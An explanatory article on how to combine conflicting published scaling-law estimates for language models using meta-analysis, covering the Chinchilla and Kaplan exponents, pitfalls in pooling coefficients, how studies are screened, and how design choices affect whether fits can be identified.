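# Combining conflicting scaling law estimates with meta-analysis

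## Scaling laws, their conflicting estimates, and the basics of meta-analysis

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of text it is trained on, or the computation used to train it. Researchers train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to models not yet built. Developers use these laws to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate how much hardware and data future models will need. Published estimates of these laws differ, sometimes widely. Medical researchers usually handle conflicting results with meta-analysis, the statistical combination of findings from separate studies. Meta-analysis can help with scaling laws too, but only after researchers work out why the estimates differ.

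### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over text held out from training. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 possible tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 on the right token.

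The loss depends on three quantities: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, counted in floating-point operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives a simple approximation that links them. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the whole run. This leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the input, but they were a small share of the total for most of the models in the paper.

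The formula that most later work builds on comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Its usual name is the Chinchilla form, after a model they trained to test their results:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size. A sets how large the penalty is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for limited training data. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss.

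Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from one of Hoffmann's plots and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 nats when the terms are added before rounding. Scaling can remove only the last two terms, which total about 0.16 nats.

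With a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N that gives the lowest loss. Increasing N shrinks the size penalty and raises the data penalty, and the minimum lies where α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. Solving for N gives

N ∝ C^a, with a = β/(α + β).

The exponent a is called the allocation exponent, and the optimal number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and the number of tokens should grow at the same rate. A model is compute-optimal if it has the best split between size and tokens for its compute budget.

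### Two studies, two exponents

Kaplan's team trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They trained them on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs followed the same 250,000-step schedule. The team excluded the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors) from the parameter count N because the trends looked cleaner without them. Their basic formulas had no irreducible loss, so on their fit each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95.

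Kaplan et al. estimated the allocation exponent at 0.73, after adjusting for a batch size (the amount of text processed per step) that was inefficient for many of the runs. Tokens should then grow only as C^0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and that training should stop well short of convergence, the point where further steps bring almost no improvement. They acknowledged that they had no solid theory to predict where the laws would hold, and that two of their trend lines contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so at least one had to break down at or before that scale.

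Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the training steps are over time, to the length of each run. They then estimated the allocation in three ways:

- **Training curves at fixed model sizes.** They trained each size for four different lengths and picked out, at every level of compute, the size with the lowest loss.
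- **IsoFLOP curves.** They fixed nine compute budgets, plotted loss against model size within each, and took the lowest point of a fitted parabola.
- **A parametric fit.** They fitted the Chinchilla form to all the final losses together and computed a from α and β.

The training curves gave a = 0.50, the IsoFLOP curves 0.49, and the parametric fit 0.46. The parametric fit was faulty, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected its estimate to 0.51. All of these estimates are far from 0.73.

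The team then tested the advice. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0, and it did better on nearly every other task the team tried. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence for the exponent, because a comparison at one budget tests one point on the line and gives little information about its slope.

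Later work has mostly supported Hoffmann's estimate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's model sizes can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 percent, but that the optimum stays near 20 tokens per parameter under all three. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found differences in the equation, training setup, data collection and fitting method, any of which can change a study's conclusion.

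### What the conflict costs a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster starts from a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and wants to know how large the optimal model will be with 1,000 times the compute. The model grows by a factor of 1,000^0.73, or about 155, if a = 0.73, but only by a factor of about 32 if a = 0.50.

| Allocation exponent | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
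|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 155 billion | 129 billion | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 32 billion | 632 billion | 20 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of about five in both model size and data, so estimates of when developers will run short of text, or how much memory the models will need to run, would differ greatly depending on the paper used.

If the Chinchilla form is right, with the refitted constants above, the 155-billion-parameter model's loss is only about 0.03 nats higher. But reducible loss falls slowly with compute, so a run with the better split could match that loss with roughly 43 percent of the compute.

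*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kaplan's law, with its exponent of 0.73 for model size, influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

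### Meta-analysis with two invented studies

The Cochrane Handbook is the standard guide for combining medical trials. Its chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process. The analyst first expresses every study's result as the same kind of number, called the effect size, and then takes a weighted average of the effect sizes. In a drug trial, the effect size might be the difference between treated and untreated patients. For scaling laws, it could be the allocation exponent.

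Imagine that study X reports a = 0.50 with a standard error of 0.02, and study Y reports 0.56 with a standard error of 0.04. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the true value by chance. The usual weight is one divided by the standard error squared, the inverse-variance weight, which gives X a weight of 2,500 and Y a weight of 625. The pooled estimate is

(2,500 × 0.50 + 625 × 0.56) / 3,125 = 0.512.

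The pooled estimate has a standard error of one over the square root of 3,125, or about 0.018, so it is slightly more precise than either study's estimate alone. Chance alone could easily produce the 0.06 gap between X and Y.

If Y instead reports 0.73 with the same standard error, the gap between the studies is over five times what chance would typically produce. Differences between studies' true values, beyond sampling error, are called heterogeneity. The same arithmetic now gives a pooled estimate of 0.546, and the standard error is still 0.018 because the formula doesn't depend on whether the studies agree. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.58 and contains neither study's estimate. Deeks and colleagues warn that in such cases the pooled value may be an effect that exists in no population.

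One option is to look for a moderator, a characteristic of the studies that explains part of the difference. For example, X may have counted every parameter while Y left some out. With only two studies, this is weak evidence, because any two studies differ in dozens of ways and each of those could seem to explain the gap. Another option is a random-effects model, which lets each study have its own true value and estimates how much those values vary. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) applies this approach to exponents from models much simpler than language models.

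### Four sources of disagreement

Before pooling anything, an analyst needs to know what kind of disagreement is present, because the remedies differ.

Some published estimates are wrong, either because of a bug or because the method misleads even when applied correctly. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on noiseless synthetic data, fitting parabolas to IsoFLOP curves still put the optimum in the wrong place whenever α and β differed. The remedy for a wrong estimate is to re-estimate it from the underlying runs or leave it out. Weighting by precision doesn't protect against such errors, because a bad fit can have a tiny standard error. For example, the reported interval for a in Hoffmann's parametric fit was 0.454 to 0.455, which would give that fit about 2,000 times the weight of the corrected estimate.

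Two estimates can both be correct but use different units, in which case the analyst has to convert them to a common unit before comparing them. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, reports an allocation exponent for the same runs under three ways of counting parameters. The exponent changes with the counting rule but hardly at all with the fitting method. Under Kaplan's rule, for example, IsoFLOP curves give 0.748 and a parametric fit gives 0.745. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the original conflict to this kind of difference, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models.

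Some estimates conflict because the training regimes really do differ. The best split of compute can depend on the data, the learning-rate schedule and how carefully the team tuned each model. Porian and colleagues trace part of the Kaplan–Hoffmann gap to such choices. Conversion can't remove these differences, but the analyst can treat the regime as a moderator, or keep only the studies that resemble the runs being forecast. It is sometimes unclear whether a difference in training should count as a regime or an error. For example, an exponent from badly tuned small models may accurately describe models trained that way, but hardly anyone would want to base a forecast on it.

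The remaining disagreement is sampling noise. Retraining the same model with a different random seed gives a slightly different loss (Kaplan's team estimated the variation at roughly 0.02), and every study has a limited number of runs. The refitted Chinchilla exponent, based on 240 runs, has a standard error of 0.018. Averaging is the right way to reduce this noise because independent random errors tend to cancel.

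Hoffmann and colleagues compare four estimates of the exponent relating optimal model size to compute: 0.50, 0.49, 0.46 and 0.73. The plain average of these estimates is 0.545, which makes the optimal model 43 times larger after a 1,000-fold rise in compute. One estimate comes from a faulty fit, and the average includes a quarter of its error. The average also mixes an exponent for parameters without embeddings with exponents for all parameters, even though these are different quantities. It weights two training regimes by how many estimates each team published, and three of the four estimates are not independent because they come from overlapping sets of runs. Adding more papers would shrink the standard error, but the average would still depend on which mistakes, counting rules and training recipes were most common in the literature.

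## Choosing which quantity to combine

Before averaging "the scaling exponent" across papers, an analyst has to find out which exponent each paper reports. Researchers use the phrase for several quantities that measure different things and have very different typical sizes.

| Exponent | What it relates | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | Each penalty in the Chinchilla form to N or D, with E kept separate | 0.348 and 0.366 (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
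| α_N | Total loss to model size, with ample data and training to convergence | 0.076 (Kaplan and colleagues) |
| α_D | Total loss to dataset size, for large models stopped early | 0.095 (Kaplan and colleagues) |
| a | Compute-optimal model size to compute | 0.73 (Kaplan and colleagues), 0.51 (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
| γ | Reducible loss to compute, at the best split | 0.178 (Pearce and Song, from the refitted law) |
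| α_C | Total loss to compute, at the best split | 0.050 (Kaplan and colleagues) |

It is tempting to treat α and α_N as two estimates of one number, since both describe how loss falls with model size. But 0.348 is over four times 0.076, and most of that gap comes from the definitions. With unlimited data, the total loss in the refitted law falls with a local exponent of about 0.106 at 100 million parameters and 0.057 at 1 billion. Kaplan's 0.076 lies between the two. (The match is loose, because the two studies used different text and counted parameters differently.)

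Even β can mean either an exponent fitted separately at each model size or a single exponent fitted jointly to all sizes. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data both ways. The separate values mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6 and averaged 0.41, while the joint fit gave 0.367.

### Deriving the two compute exponents

The exponents a and γ both follow from the Chinchilla form once the compute budget is fixed. The best split is where α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, because the derivative of E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β with respect to N is zero there. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the full formulas in Hoffmann and colleagues for the best model size and number of tokens:

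N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

The power of C in the first formula is the allocation exponent a. To get the compute–loss exponent, put N* and D* back into the two penalties. The size penalty A/N^α then shrinks as C to the power −α·β/(α+β), and the data penalty B/D^β shrinks as C to the power −β·α/(α+β). These are the same power, so the whole reducible loss follows a single power law:

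L* − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is always smaller than both α and β, and is half their value when they are equal, because extra compute has to go toward both a larger model and more data.

The allocation exponent a depends only on the ratio of α to β. If both doubled, a would stay the same and γ would double. Two studies can therefore agree exactly on how to split compute but disagree by a factor of two on how quickly compute reduces the loss.

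Besiroglu's refitted law, to more decimal places, is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

It gives a = 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.513, γ = 0.1272/0.7136 = 0.178 and G = 0.120. For a budget of 10^21 operations, the optimum is 2.78 billion parameters and 60.0 billion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter. At that optimum, the size penalty is 0.250 nats and the data penalty is 0.238, so the reducible loss is 0.488 and the total loss is 2.306.

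### What subtracting E does to the exponent

Doubling the compute from 10^21 lowers the reducible loss by 11.6 percent but the total loss by only 2.5 percent, because 1.817 of the 2.306 nats don't change with compute. On a log-log plot, the local slope of the total loss has absolute value γ·(L − E)/L, which is 0.178 × 0.488/2.306 = 0.038 at 10^21. This slope shrinks as compute grows, unlike the exponent of the reducible loss, which is constant.

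| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Exponent of reducible loss | Local slope of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.110 | 2.927 | 0.178 | 0.068 |
| 10^21 | 0.488 | 2.306 | 0.178 | 0.038 |
| 10^23 | 0.215 | 2.032 | 0.178 | 0.019 |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.178 | 0.009 |

Suppose one team trains models at 10^19 and 10^21 operations and fits a straight line to the total losses on logarithmic axes. Its exponent will be 0.052. A second team that subtracts E from the same losses before fitting the line will get 0.178, more than three times as much. The first team's exponent is close to Kaplan's 0.050, but its line predicts a loss of 1.43 nats at 10^25 operations, well below the refitted law's floor of 1.82.

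Published results show the same effect. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) fitted one set of training runs and got an exponent of 0.048 without an irreducible loss and 0.074 with one. They also fitted points read off a plot in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Including an irreducible loss raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and greatly improved the fit. In their survey of the literature, nearly all the studies that fitted total loss found exponents near 0.05. Barkeshli and colleagues used six models from the openly released Pythia family and found a nearly twofold difference in the exponent for model size between the two kinds of fit.

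Kaplan's compute exponent differs from Hoffmann's in more than whether E is subtracted. Pearce and Song simulated losses from the refitted law, counted compute without embeddings, used Kaplan's small model sizes and fitted his formula, which has no E. They got an exponent of 0.069, fairly close to the 0.057 that Kaplan's team found before adjusting for batch size.

Pooling only studies that include E helps, but the accuracy of the exponent then depends on the estimate of E, which is often poor. When Ferbach and colleagues raised the upper limit on E in steps, the fitted exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.074. A more flexible formula with two power laws fitted the same runs better and gave an E of about 0.11, compared with 1.05 from the single power law. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a similar problem in fitting the Chinchilla form to particle physics models. The irreducible loss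 could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in the quality of the fit, because β shifted to compensate.

Comparisons between exponents from the same study are less sensitive to the assumed E. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits compute–loss exponents for models trained on text and images, and lowering E reduced all of them. But even with E at 5 percent of its fitted value, the exponent for image-and-text data in models with a separate image encoder was 0.144, still about twice the 0.073 for text. The ratio of two exponents fitted in the same way may therefore be worth pooling even when the exponents themselves are not.

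### Why the coefficients can't be averaged one by one

Averaging all five fitted numbers to recover a complete curve doesn't avoid the problem of ambiguous exponents, and the sizes of A and B also depend on the units. The refitted law has A = 482 when N is measured in parameters and A = 3.9 when N is measured in millions of parameters, although the curve is identical. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that multiplying every parameter count by a constant changes A and leaves α almost unchanged. Adding a constant to every count, which is roughly what happens when a study includes embeddings, changes both. In their tests, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481 as they shifted the counts by up to 40 million parameters in either direction.

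The coefficients also depend on which formula is fitted. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power k before adding E. The formula for a is unchanged, but the compute–loss exponent becomes kγ, and they warn that fitted values of A, B, α and β don't carry over from one form to the other. The formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) multiplies its power-law terms by the difference between E and the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so its coefficients differ from Chinchilla's even where the two curves coincide.

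The coefficients are still correlated after units and formulas have been matched. B is the data penalty for a model trained on a single token, since D^β is 1 when D is 1. The Chinchilla runs used billions of tokens, so B is an extrapolation across more than nine orders of magnitude. If β is slightly larger, B must be much larger to fit the same measured losses, and the errors in the two nearly cancel within the range of the data. A and α are correlated in the same way.

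In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, the errors in B and β largely offset each other, so the predicted loss is more certain than their standard errors suggest. B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, and β has a standard error of about 0.02. Changing β by one standard error changes D^β by a factor of 1.6 at 60 billion tokens. If the two errors were independent, the predicted loss would be uncertain by roughly 0.2 nats in the middle of the data, yet the law fits most of the runs far more closely than that. When the team put back five runs excluded as outliers, B rose to 12,530 and β to 0.452, but the predicted loss at 2.78 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens changed by only about 0.01 nats. The allocation exponent was less stable. The new α and β imply 0.57, although the paper's table lists 0.512. Some designs can barely separate the coefficients. On Wikipedia text, *Tokens-per-Parameter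 Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports A = 4.26 million from one choice of training runs and 239 from another.

Hoffmann's original fit and the refit illustrate the problem with averaging coefficients, because they describe nearly the same losses with very different coefficients. They should not be pooled in a real meta-analysis, since one is faulty and both come from overlapping runs. Hoffmann's fit has E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Averaging each coefficient across the two fits gives E = 1.7553, A = 444.2, α = 0.3435, B = 1,248 and β = 0.3254.

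| | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Averaged coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data penalty at 60 billion tokens | 0.349 | 0.238 | 0.389 |
| Loss at 2.78 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens | 2.297 | 2.306 | 2.397 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| Optimal tokens per parameter at 10^21 | 34 | 22 | 66 |

The two fits agree on the loss to within 0.01 nats, but the curve with averaged parameters differs from both by about 0.1 nats. It also puts the optimum at 66 tokens per parameter, almost twice the higher of the two original estimates. The refit's large B dominates the average of B, but that value was fitted with a steeper β than the averaged one.

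Averaging the logarithms of A and B fixes most of the problem in this example, giving a loss of 2.296 and 27 tokens per parameter. This works only because each study has the same weight for every coefficient. A meta-analysis that pools each coefficient separately weights the studies by how precisely they estimate that coefficient, so one study might get more weight for B and another for β. If log B is weighted three to one in favour of the refit and β three to one in favour of Hoffmann's fit, the data penalty is 0.71 nats, about twice the larger of the originals. Analysts who want a pooled curve have to combine the coefficients jointly, using their covariances (multivariate pooling). It is simpler to compute the quantity of interest from each study's complete curve and average the results, which gives a loss of 2.301 in this example.

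### Matching the quantity to the forecast

The allocation exponent is the natural choice for a forecaster who wants to know how quickly demand for data and memory will grow as budgets rise. It doesn't depend on the unit of loss, and multiplying every parameter count by a constant doesn't change it. But it doesn't give the starting point for that growth. Two studies could both find a = 0.5 while one put the optimum at 20 tokens per parameter and the other at 60.

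A developer deciding how to split a particular budget needs the level as well as the slope. The best quantity to combine is then the optimal number of tokens per parameter at a stated budget, averaged on a logarithmic scale because it is a ratio. The budget matters even when the exponents are nearly equal. In the refitted law, the optimum falls from 22 tokens per parameter at 10^21 operations to 18 at Chinchilla's budget of about 5.8 × 10^23. The ratio becomes very uncertain far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 operations and above, and Videau and colleagues report that the optima under their formula and Chinchilla's can differ 100-fold at the largest budgets. A budget that most of the studies reach or nearly reach is therefore a safer choice.

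Predicted loss at a stated budget suits questions about how well a planned model will perform. It uses the whole curve, so errors in the coefficients can cancel, and it doesn't matter whether a study subtracted E. But the studies must measure loss on comparable text with comparable tokens, which rules out pooling raw predictions from most pairs of papers. The compute–loss exponent γ avoids the problem of mismatched loss units and suits forecasts of how fast more compute will reduce the loss. Pooling it requires a credible estimate of E from every study.

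Forecasters often estimate how much compute a target loss will require. This is the most fragile quantity, because the loss curve is so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Hoffmann's fit and the refit differ by 0.01 nats at 10^21 operations, but reaching a loss of 2.0 nats takes 0.8 × 10^23 operations under Hoffmann's fit and 2.5 × 10^23 under the refit, a threefold difference.

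The gap can be much wider. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and searched for curves that fit each set at least as well as the one found by the standard procedure. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the best fit. But on a synthetic dataset, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. A pooled estimate of required compute should therefore start from the range of curves consistent with each study's runs, because using only the best fit from each study would hide most of the uncertainty.

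## Finding studies and screening their designs

Deeks and colleagues warn in a section of their chapter titled "Do not start here!" that pooled results can be very misleading if reviewers haven't first settled which studies qualify, how to find them and how much to trust each one. These steps are harder in scaling research than in medicine because there is no registry of scaling experiments and papers often leave out details that affect the results.

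### Searching and deciding what qualifies

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a standard used by medical reviewers, sets out what a review should report, including where the reviewers searched, which studies qualified and how they selected them. A review of scaling laws can follow the same rules.

The search can start from several existing lists of papers. An early one, *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), published by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, tabulates scaling laws for many tasks and architectures from papers published since 2015. It includes papers that reported an empirical law, proposed a better formula or fitting method, offered a theory of scaling, or linked scaling to lower-level properties of models. These criteria suit an overview of the field but are too broad for pooling, since a theory paper may contain no estimate.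 Li and colleagues later surveyed 51 papers. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews over 50 studies and draws practical guidelines from them, but does not pool any estimates.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows how few papers pass a strict screening rule. Its team wanted designs used to fit a scaling law in both N and D, and fixed a protocol before collecting candidates. The 206 candidates were Li's 51 papers, 6 that the team already cited, and 149 results from title searches.

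| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Law has only one variable | 102 |
| No parametric law | 66 |
| Duplicate entry | 6 |
| Training ratios or protocol not recoverable | 8 |
| Usable design | 24 |

The team made 52 of the 206 decisions from the abstract alone, so it may have missed a few usable designs. Of the 24 papers on the list, Besiroglu's refit uses Hoffmann's runs, so those two are not independent. Others go beyond ordinary language models to study low-precision training, mixtures of text and images, or networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token.

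The inclusion rule has to suit the quantity being pooled. For the allocation exponent a, the rule could admit any study that trained language models from scratch, varied both N and D, stated what N counts, and reported a or enough information to compute it. Some of the 102 papers with one-variable laws might then qualify, because reviewers can estimate a from IsoFLOP curves without fitting a formula for the whole loss surface. The rule should also allow only one estimate per set of runs, and reviewers should write the rule down before they see how each study would change the average.

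### What to record from each study

Li and colleagues end their survey with a checklist for people who fit scaling laws. With a few additions, it also works as a coding sheet for a meta-analysis.

| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Range | Smallest and largest N, D and D/N, and the number of separate training runs |
| Counting rules | Whether N and C include embeddings, and whether C is 6ND or a fuller count |
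| Schedule and tuning | Learning-rate schedule, warmup, batch size, and whether the team retuned them at each size |
| Tokenizer | Type, vocabulary size, and the unit of D and of the loss |
| Data | Training text, evaluation text, and any repetition |
| Points in the fit | Final or intermediate checkpoints, smoothing, and dropped runs |
| Fitting method | Formula, objective, optimizer and starting values |
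| Uncertainty | Standard error or interval, and how the team computed it |

"Not reported" should be its own value, because guessing a detail from a paper's date or laboratory would hide that it is missing. Even small omissions can matter. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, 127 graduate students followed the same written protocol, each on three of 18 datasets. They all used the same random seed, yet the fitted exponents for the same model and dataset varied by about 14 percent on average between students. The study attributes this to steps the protocol left open, such as how to encode categories and fill in missing values. For an exponent of 0.35, 14 percent is 0.05, more than twice the standard error of β in the refitted Chinchilla law. The students fitted simple models to only seven points per curve, so the variation for language models could be quite different,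 but a standard error from a single study does not include this kind of variation.

### What papers leave out

Li and colleagues counted how many of the 51 papers give the information a reader would need to repeat the analysis.

| Information | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definition of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
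| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Metric scores or checkpoints | 17 |

Of the 51 papers, six fitted no scaling law and at least 17 fitted one without describing how. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

To see whether the missing details matter, Li and colleagues refitted laws to three sets of runs: their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and the runs of Porian and colleagues. The fitted optimum depended on the range of tokens per parameter (D/N). When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimum above 10^22 operations was below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. An analyst who doesn't know the range could read such an optimum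 as a finding about language models, when it partly reflects which ratios the team tested. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the optimum substantially.

When all model sizes shared one learning rate, the fitted law also varied greatly with the choice of rate. The rate that suited the 1-billion-parameter models produced the tightest fit, while the rate that suited the 12-million-parameter models came closest to Hoffmann's law. Neither a tight fit nor agreement with a famous result is therefore good evidence that a team tuned its models well.

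In Porian's runs, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count N changed the law substantially, and the difference grew with scale. Leaving them out of the compute count C, or using 6ND instead of a fuller count, made little difference. A coding sheet therefore needs separate entries for how each study counted N and C.

The starting values of the fitting algorithm can determine the result. The optimizer adjusts an initial guess until the fit stops improving, which can happen at a solution that is only locally best. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, starting from Hoffmann's published coefficients returned almost exactly Hoffmann's law, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A refit that starts from the published answer is a weak test of that answer. Using intermediate checkpoints made the fits more stable only some of the time. Kaplan's formula failed in every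 variation Li and colleagues tried, implying each time that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect that missing details in Kaplan's paper are part of the reason.

### Why one ratio can't separate model size from data

Some designs can't determine the coefficients however well a team reports and fits them. Suppose every run in a study uses the same number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN. The Chinchilla form becomes

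L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β.

Both penalties now depend only on N. If α and β are equal, they merge into a single term,

L = E + ψ/N^α, with ψ = A + B/k^α.

The runs determine ψ, but any A and B that give the same ψ fit them equally well. For example, let α = β = 0.35 and k = 20. One law has A = 400 and B = 1,000, and another has A = 575 and B = 500. In both, ψ is about 750, so they predict the same loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, their predictions for a 1-billion-parameter model differ by 0.05 nats. Their optimal splits differ much more, at about 14 tokens per parameter for the first law and 0.7 for the second.

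Real exponents usually differ a little, so the two terms aren't exactly proportional. But with Hoffmann's rounded exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio between the terms changes by a factor of only about 1.3 as N grows from 10 million to 1 billion. Only that small change distinguishes A from B in the fit, and noise in the losses can easily hide it.

The condition number measures how serious the problem is. For each run, the predicted loss changes by N^−α per unit of A and by D^−β per unit of B, which gives two columns of values across all runs. If the columns are nearly proportional, a rise in A can offset a fall in B. The sums of squares and cross-products of the columns form a 2 × 2 matrix, and its condition number κ is the larger eigenvalue divided by the smaller. The worst-determined combination of A and B is √κ times as uncertain as the best-determined one, or ten times as uncertain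 when κ is 100.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* proves that when all runs share one ratio, κ grows as 1/ε² as the gap ε = |α − β| shrinks. With Hoffmann's exponents, the 14 model sizes in the team's experiments and a single ratio between 1 and 20, κ is between 1,000 and 10,000. The refitted exponents differ by 0.018 instead of 0.06, which by the same rule would make κ about 11 times larger. The complete fit is even less well determined because it must also estimate E and the exponents, which adds another direction that the runs barely constrain.

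### A threshold for the spread of ratios

Training at several ratios helps because B's column is then A's column multiplied by a different factor, k^−β, at each ratio (when α and β are close). The more these factors vary, the easier it is to tell the columns apart. For K ratios k₁ to k_K, the paper's test compares the variance of the factors with a threshold:

V = mean(k^−2β) − [mean(k^−β)]²

τ = [1 + mean(k^−2β)]² / κ_target

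A design passes if V ≥ τ, which keeps κ at or below the chosen target, here 100. A design with only one ratio has zero variance and always fails. A team can apply the test before training anything, because it requires only the ratios and a rough value of β.

Gadre and colleagues fitted a law for overtrained models using ratios of 20 and 320. Bhagia and colleagues used four ratios between 20 and 200 for the OLMo ladder, a series of small models whose results they used to predict the performance of larger ones.

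| | Gadre and colleagues | Bhagia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios k | 20, 320 | 20, 40, 100, 200 |
| β | 0.242 | 0.24 |
| k^−β | 0.484, 0.248 | 0.487, 0.413, 0.331, 0.280 |
| Mean of k^−β | 0.366 | 0.378 |
| Mean of k^−2β | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| V | 0.0140 | 0.0062 |
| τ | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |
| κ | 94 | 210 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The design with more ratios fails because its extremes are closer together and its two middle ratios lower the variance further. But the difference between the designs is smaller than the pass/fail results suggest. The square roots of 94 and 210 are about 10 and 14, so the second design is less than 50% worse. Gadre's pass also depends on giving each ratio equal weight. Four of the five runs were at 20 and one was at 320, and weighting by run raises κ to 108, just past the target.

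The formula approximates κ without using the actual model sizes. For ratios of 20 and 100 with β = 0.28, it gives 208, while the exact value for ten of the team's model sizes is 80. The exact κ is easy to compute from the planned N and D, and the paper recommends using it for the final decision.

### Do varied designs predict better?

The team trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five text collections. For the narrow design, it trained each model size at the same 12 tokens-per-parameter ratios, all between 1 and 5. For the varied design, it paired ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio differed from run to run. It then fitted four scaling formulas to each design and tested them on larger, held-out models and datasets.

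The varied design had the lower prediction error in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. The team repeated the fit 30 times, with different random seeds, for each of 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, but trained only one model for each pair of N and D, so the comparisons weren't separate experiments. The varied design still had the lower error on average in 49 of the 50 combinations. Its advantage was smaller on test runs along the narrow design's own ratios, where it had the lower error in 72 percent of comparisons.

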